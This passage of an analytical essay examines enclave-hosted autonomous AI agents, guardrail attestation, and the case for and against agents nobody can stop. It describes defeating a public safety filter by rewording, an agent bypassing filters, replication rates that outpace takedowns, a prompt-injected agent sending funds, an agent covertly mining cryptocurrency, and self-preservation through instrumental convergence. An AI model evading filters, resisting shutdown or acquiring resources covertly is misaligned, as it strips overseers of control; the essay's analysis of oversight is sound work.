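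People can have a stake in an agent through a token it didn't issue. tee_hee_he did not issue the TEE token, but its first post gave out its wallet address, according to ChainCatcher, so anyone could have sent it some. Such a gift can affect an agent only if its program reads its balance or the token's price, which can be checked in the code.

### Proof that a filter ran

Developers could try to contain all these influences with a guardrail, a filter that checks what an agent is about to say or do. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users verify that the filter ran. It works like this:

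1. The enclave loads and measures a public program that contains the filter.
2. The developer's agent, which stays private, loads afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover it.
3. A user sends a message *x*. The agent drafts a response, and the filter checks it.
4. The enclave signs a quote containing the program's measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*), where *r* is the final response.
5. The user compares both with the published program and the conversation.

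The test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on services such as Telegram. The check caught every attempt to alter the filter, the quote or the response. Responses took about a third longer, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of about a cent.

The proof is sound but covers only the filter. In a test on toxic conversations, the safety filter, Llama Guard 3, recognised 54% of the unsafe examples. If an agent drafted five differently worded versions of something unsafe, and the filter judged each independently, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95%.

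Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can study the public filter, find wording that defeats it, and still show users a valid proof. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice. They also warn that a private agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter, so they suggest letting developers add prompts but not programs. They don't want anyone to advertise the system as proof of safety.

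It is even less suitable as proof of independence. The tee_hee_he makers published their agent's code so people could look for hidden control, but this system deliberately keeps the agent secret. The agent's prompt could contain the phrase about the heron. A post praising the developer's favourite token is neither toxic nor necessarily false, so it falls outside what the filter is meant to block.

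### What a careful claim would state

Most of these influences are compatible with independence from the makers, as long as the makers have no special share in them.

| Influence | Compatible with independence from the makers? | What the makers should state |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written before launch | Yes, if they are public and the makers can't change them | The full prompt and the date they lost the power to edit it |
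| Training of the model | Yes, if the makers had no part in it | The model's hash, who trained it and any further training |
| Messages from the public | Yes, if the makers' own messages get no special treatment | What the agent reads, and the most that one message can make it do |
| A phrase agreed beforehand | No | That they know of none |
| Token money | Yes, if the makers own too little to matter | Their holdings, and whether the code reads the price |

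The makers of the grant-giving agent might say: "Since 1 March, none of us has been able to use the agent's accounts, change its code or edit its instructions. We wrote those instructions, which favour artists who have never had a grant. The agent runs an unmodified model that an unrelated company released a year before we started. It reads only the five artists' websites, and nothing written there can make it pay out more than $50 a day. We own none of its tokens and know of no phrase that triggers special behaviour in its model."

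A checker with the quote, the code and the model's hash could confirm most of this, but would have to trust the last sentence. The $50 daily limit makes that easier, because it caps what anyone could gain each day from a secret phrase.

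## Should anyone build an agent that no human can stop?

The makers of the grant-giving agent could truthfully publish that statement even though the agent's host could still switch it off. Some developers want to remove this last form of human control, while others consider it the only safeguard left once the makers have locked themselves out.

Allen and colleagues call an agent that nobody can shut down an "Unstoppable Autonomous Agent". None is known to exist, but a person might launch one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

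### The case for one

tee_hee_he's makers ended their description of it with a short manifesto. "We believe not in trust, but in attestation," Nous Research and Teleport wrote. They regarded an agent's accounts as its property, and held that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend." They also compared a supervised agent to a tightrope walker in safety ropes, whom nobody really wants to watch. In practice they were more cautious, since they kept a seven-day release and a power plug.

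Ritual, the blockchain company, lists "immortality" and "emancipation" among seven properties that make up autonomy. It wants a blockchain whose rules can schedule agents and revive them automatically.

The *Autonomous TEE Manifesto*, by a group called Poetic Technologies, is about chips, though its title suggests a similar demand. According to Oasis Network's *TEEs and Web3*, it proposes enclaves with open-source hardware and software. A member of the group makes the same argument in *Project T-TEE*, a discussion on the Flashbots forum. Open designs would make agents less dependent on Intel's assurances about its own chips, but people could still stop the agents by cutting the power.

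### What the builders told interviewers

Hu and colleagues give the fullest account of why people want these agents, based on interviews with 13 people. They found the interviewees by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, and spoke to each for 60 to 90 minutes. The group included developers and founders at cloud companies, researchers and the creator of a social app. They also used ten recorded talks, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. One member of the team sorted the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed the results.

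The interviewees didn't agree on what a decentralised agent is. One pointed out that the models, and the logic connecting them, usually run outside any blockchain. But they were all motivated by distrust of people. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do," one developer said. Another said buyers trust an agent that holds its own keys because no insider can suddenly sell everything. Several disliked the power of central companies.

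Hu and colleagues use the term "intelligence as commons" for the hope that a community could share an agent that no member owns, for example to distribute grants or moderate a group. The app's creator said everyone could see whether such an agent had followed the approved proposal, and it would keep carrying out the policy as people came and went.

All the interviewees had deployed such agents, so the study is better evidence of builders' hopes than of agents' performance. The claim that AIs don't trick people is particularly weak. Hu and colleagues themselves list deception among the known faults of language models, and a dishonest person can deceive people through an agent.

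Most of these benefits don't require an unstoppable agent:

| Benefit | What it requires | Must the agent be unstoppable? |
|---|---|---|
| No insider can take the money | A key that exists only in the enclave, and code that insiders can't replace | No |
| Nobody can fake the agent's voice | Exclusive control of the account, or signed posts | No |
| A community can rely on the agent | Public rules that no member can change alone, and a spare host | No |
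| No authority can silence the agent | Operation against the will of hosts, platforms and courts | Yes |

An agent that publishes reports from a country that imprisons journalists is more useful if the government can't stop it. But the same design would protect an agent that publishes stolen medical records, because its code can't reliably distinguish a censor from a court protecting the patients.

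### Errors that nobody can correct

The main objection is that language models make mistakes, and an unstoppable agent would keep making them. Hu and colleagues call this a paradox because developers remove the need to trust an operator but then have to trust the model. The app's creator reported that agents on it had published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. One large gift could prolong the problem by paying a small agent's bills for decades.

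*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives examples of costly mistakes. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody about $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had injected a command, and no bank could reverse either payment.

Marino and Juels identify three ways in which cryptocurrency makes harm by agents worse:

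- Autonomy: nobody can easily halt an agent's transactions or delete a harmful smart contract that it has launched.
- Anonymity: a blockchain address carries no name, so investigators may not find the agent, or even learn that an agent was responsible.
- Automaticity: a smart contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can work for an agent without trusting it or knowing what it is.

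In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency, and the agent starts a pyramid scheme. The scheme's contract can keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped. Shutting down an agent isn't always enough, so they also want researchers to study kill switches for the contracts that agents create.

They acknowledge several objections. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, exchanges can often identify their customers, and critics may see only familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by agents. They reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale, tend to make mistakes, and may seek money to pursue some other goal. The two payments support only part of this argument, since a careless person could have made either one. But the owner of an ordinary agent can switch it off after the first bad payment, before it makes a second.

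Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues reach a broader conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that ceding more control to an agent increases the risks to people, and they worry most about safety. They call an agent "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code without fixed limits. The grant-giving agent wouldn't qualify even if nobody could stop it, because its code allows so few actions. A coding agent on a company's server might qualify even if its owner can switch it off. The most dangerous agent would have wide freedom to act and nobody able to intervene.

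### Who answers for the harm?

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that responsibility disappears among the many parties that keep such an agent running. They divide the technology into six layers: cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, a network of rented machines, the enclave and the agent. At each layer, someone has a good reason to deny responsibility. The cable company carries everyone's data, the machine's owner can't see into the enclave, and the chip's manufacturer can't get into it either. The agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

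That explains why a victim might struggle to get help from any of these companies. It doesn't show that nobody is responsible, because the list of layers leaves out the people who launched the agent. They chose its code and task, and chose to give up the power to correct it.

Hu and Rong also overstate how hard existing agents are to stop. They describe Spore.fun as close to maximally sovereign and write that its developers can't terminate its agents, but the developers kept a kill switch.

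Even an operator who accepts responsibility may die or lose the keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls an agent left without an owner "feral". Running out of money only pauses such an agent, and anyone can revive it by sending more. The paper presents a deliberately fictional rule, dated 2035, that every agent must have a human owner and a named heir, and then describes ways to defeat it. Attackers forge death certificates to steal agents, and an agent hires people to help it pose as its own human heir. A real rule requiring a human owner would have a similar weakness, since it would depend on how well someone checks that the owner is human.

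### What unstoppability would require

Locking out the operator doesn't bring an agent much closer to being unstoppable. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn enough to cover its costs | Whoever controls its machine or an account it needs |
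| 3. Replication-persistent | Continue through copies on other machines | People who remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own strategies and code when conditions change | No single organisation |

tee_hee_he was at level 1 despite its enclave, because its makers supplied everything it needed. The third level depends on this condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

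Here λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies appear, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them. Suppose both are rates per existing copy, and copies appear and disappear independently. The expected number of copies after time *t* is then:

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) · e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown)*t*)

If each copy made new copies at a rate of 0.20 a week and disappeared at a rate of 0.25, 100 copies would dwindle to about seven in a year. If the rates were swapped, the average number would grow, but an agent that began as a single copy would still have an 80% chance of dying out, because the first few copies might all disappear. Real copies aren't independent, because they share code and perhaps a model provider or a wallet, so one flaw or one closed account could stop them all.

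The fourth level conflicts with attestation. An agent that rewrites its program changes its measurement, and nobody can have audited the new version in advance. The agent that is hardest to stop would therefore also be the hardest to verify, unless a fixed, measured program limited what it could change. With such limits, followers could still rely on the old checks.

### How close agents were in 2026

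Allen and colleagues reviewed the evidence in August 2026. In one study, models created separate working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside machines but not the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Allen and colleagues also cite a finding that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

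An agent may also seek resources without being told to. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. The agent was running on the researchers' own equipment, so they could stop it.

Few agents earn enough to cover their costs, which remains an obstacle to independence. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, adds that small errors accumulate over long tasks and that agents often damage their own abilities when they try to improve themselves. It still describes fully independent agents as a near-term possibility.

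Better models will probably overcome the obstacles that depend on skill. Other obstacles depend on whether companies demand identification, accept an agent's money or close its account. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access." Companies can still isolate a harmful agent this way if nobody can switch it off.

### Expiry dates and spending caps

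Developers can limit an agent's harm without giving anyone power over it. For example, they can put an expiry date in the measured code, so that the agent sends any remaining money to a recipient named in advance and then stops by itself. tee_hee_he's seven-day release also limited how long a fault could last, but by returning the account to the makers.

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose each day. The grant-giving agent's cap is $50 a day, so if it also expired 90 days after launch, it could waste at most $4,500. To enforce the expiry date, the code would need a clock that the host can't delay.

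Allen and colleagues prefer such limits to relying on reputation, because an agent's reputation suffers only after it has done harm. They also suggest circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. However, an outsider able to provoke unusual behaviour could trip the breaker to silence the agent. Spending caps also don't limit what an agent says, and a false post that costs almost nothing can still move a token's price.

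### A stop that needs several people

Someone may therefore have to intervene. The app's creator suggested a group of signers who could jointly freeze an agent, and another interviewee wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch defeats the purpose of trustlessness because it keeps control with people at the centre. This is a good objection to a switch that the operator alone controls, but it is weaker if several unrelated people have to agree and can only stop the agent.

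Suppose seven people can sign a stop order, and each has an independent 60% chance of being reachable within an hour. If a stop needs four signatures, the chance of getting them in that hour is about 71%. If it needs two, the chance is about 98%, but any two members could then silence the agent for their own reasons. A stop should need two signatures for an agent that can lose a lot of money in an hour, and four for one that mainly publishes opinions.

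### A key that can only stop the agent

Developers could separate the power to stop an agent from all other powers by giving the signers a stop-only key. It might work like this:

1. The makers put the signers' public keys in the agent's measured code.
2. To stop the agent, enough signers approve a message in a smart contract.
3. Before each action, the agent reads the contract. If it finds a valid stop, it does nothing more. If it can't get a recent reading, it waits.
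4. The key-management service also reads the contract and gives no keys to a stopped agent.
5. The code responds to the signers' keys in no other way, so they can't post, spend money or change the program.

An enclave makes this kind of stop more dependable. One of the interviewed developers said it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. With an enclave, only the approved code can get the agent's keys, and every copy of that code checks for the stop and obeys it. Anyone who removed the check would change the code's measurement and get no keys. This assumes that the hardware is sound and that nobody can approve a new version without the check.

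The makers' exclusion from the agent's accounts survives intact, because the stop-only key reveals no password. Non-interference is less certain, since the signers, like a host, could threaten to stop the agent unless it does as they say. An agent that weighs its options would give in if:

*p* · *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the signers carry out the threat, *V* is the value the agent places on continuing, and *c* is the cost of obeying. The grant-giving agent is safe from such threats because it reads no messages and its code gives it no way to obey. An agent that reads replies on X and is instructed to survive is much more exposed.

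Leaving survival out of the instructions would help but might not reduce *V* to zero. Allen and colleagues mention instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek resources and self-preservation because both are useful for almost any goal. An agent with work to finish has a reason to avoid being stopped. Restricting what the agent can do in response to a threat is therefore safer than relying on it to be indifferent to being stopped.

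A key that can also restart the agent gives its holders much more influence than one that can only stop it permanently. Suppose the grant-giving agent always picks one of its five artists, and that the artist a signer favours wins 60% of the time on the one day in four when her website has new work, but only 10% of the time on other days. She would expect to win 45 of the fund's 200 grants. If the signers paused the agent on all other days, she would expect to win 120, and her expected income would rise from $2,250 to $6,000 without the signers touching the agent's money. A permanent stop can't be used this way because it works only once.

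The signers should therefore be independent of the makers, own none of the agent's tokens and gain nothing when it stops. The makers could then say that any four of seven named people can end the agent but can't use that power to speak or spend as the agent. A single host can usually stop an agent already, so this gives more people that power without creating a new kind of control.

For most agents, letting several independent signers permanently stop them seems clearly better than having no stop. It preserves nearly everything the interviewees wanted, and it lets people shut down an agent with a fault its makers didn't foresee. The exception is an agent meant to defy an authority, because that authority could force the signers to stop it. Anyone who builds such an agent without a stop needs very tight limits on what it can do, since those limits will be the only protection against its mistakes.

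### The law on oversight and responsibility

The law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal actors, so liability generally falls on the people who develop, deploy or operate them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. No court is known to have decided who is liable for an enclave-hosted agent whose operator has given up control.

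Hu and colleagues interviewed a developer who thought that responsibility follows control. The developer said the team hadn't launched the token connected with its agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does." Giving up that control wouldn't necessarily free a team from responsibility, because a court could find that launching an agent with no means of stopping it was itself negligent.

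American courts and prosecutors have faced a similar problem with Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't sanction the service's unchangeable smart contracts as property, because nobody could own or control them. But the criminal case against one of the developers, Roman Storm, who had been charged in August 2023, continued, and he went on trial in the summer of 2025. Allen and colleagues explain that the case against him depended on the effort of running a service, not on having written the contracts. US financial rules similarly apply mainly to businesses that exchange or transmit money for others. If an agent sets up and runs such a service by itself, it is unclear who counts as the operator.

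The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly, requiring the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. An unstoppable agent could hardly comply, but one that tells jokes or gives small grants to artists would probably not count as high-risk. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

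A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software as well as physical goods. A manufacturer can often avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product left its control. Makers who lock themselves out might benefit from this rule, but a victim could argue that the missing stop was a defect from the start. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside a business, so it might not apply to an experiment like tee_hee_he.

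*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving agents a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine them or order them to carry insurance. It warns that developers might use this status to avoid responsibility, and would also hold liable anyone who enables or profits from an agent. A fine would be hard to collect from an agent whose ether only its enclave can spend, so its makers would have to deposit a bond before launch, while someone could still be made to pay.
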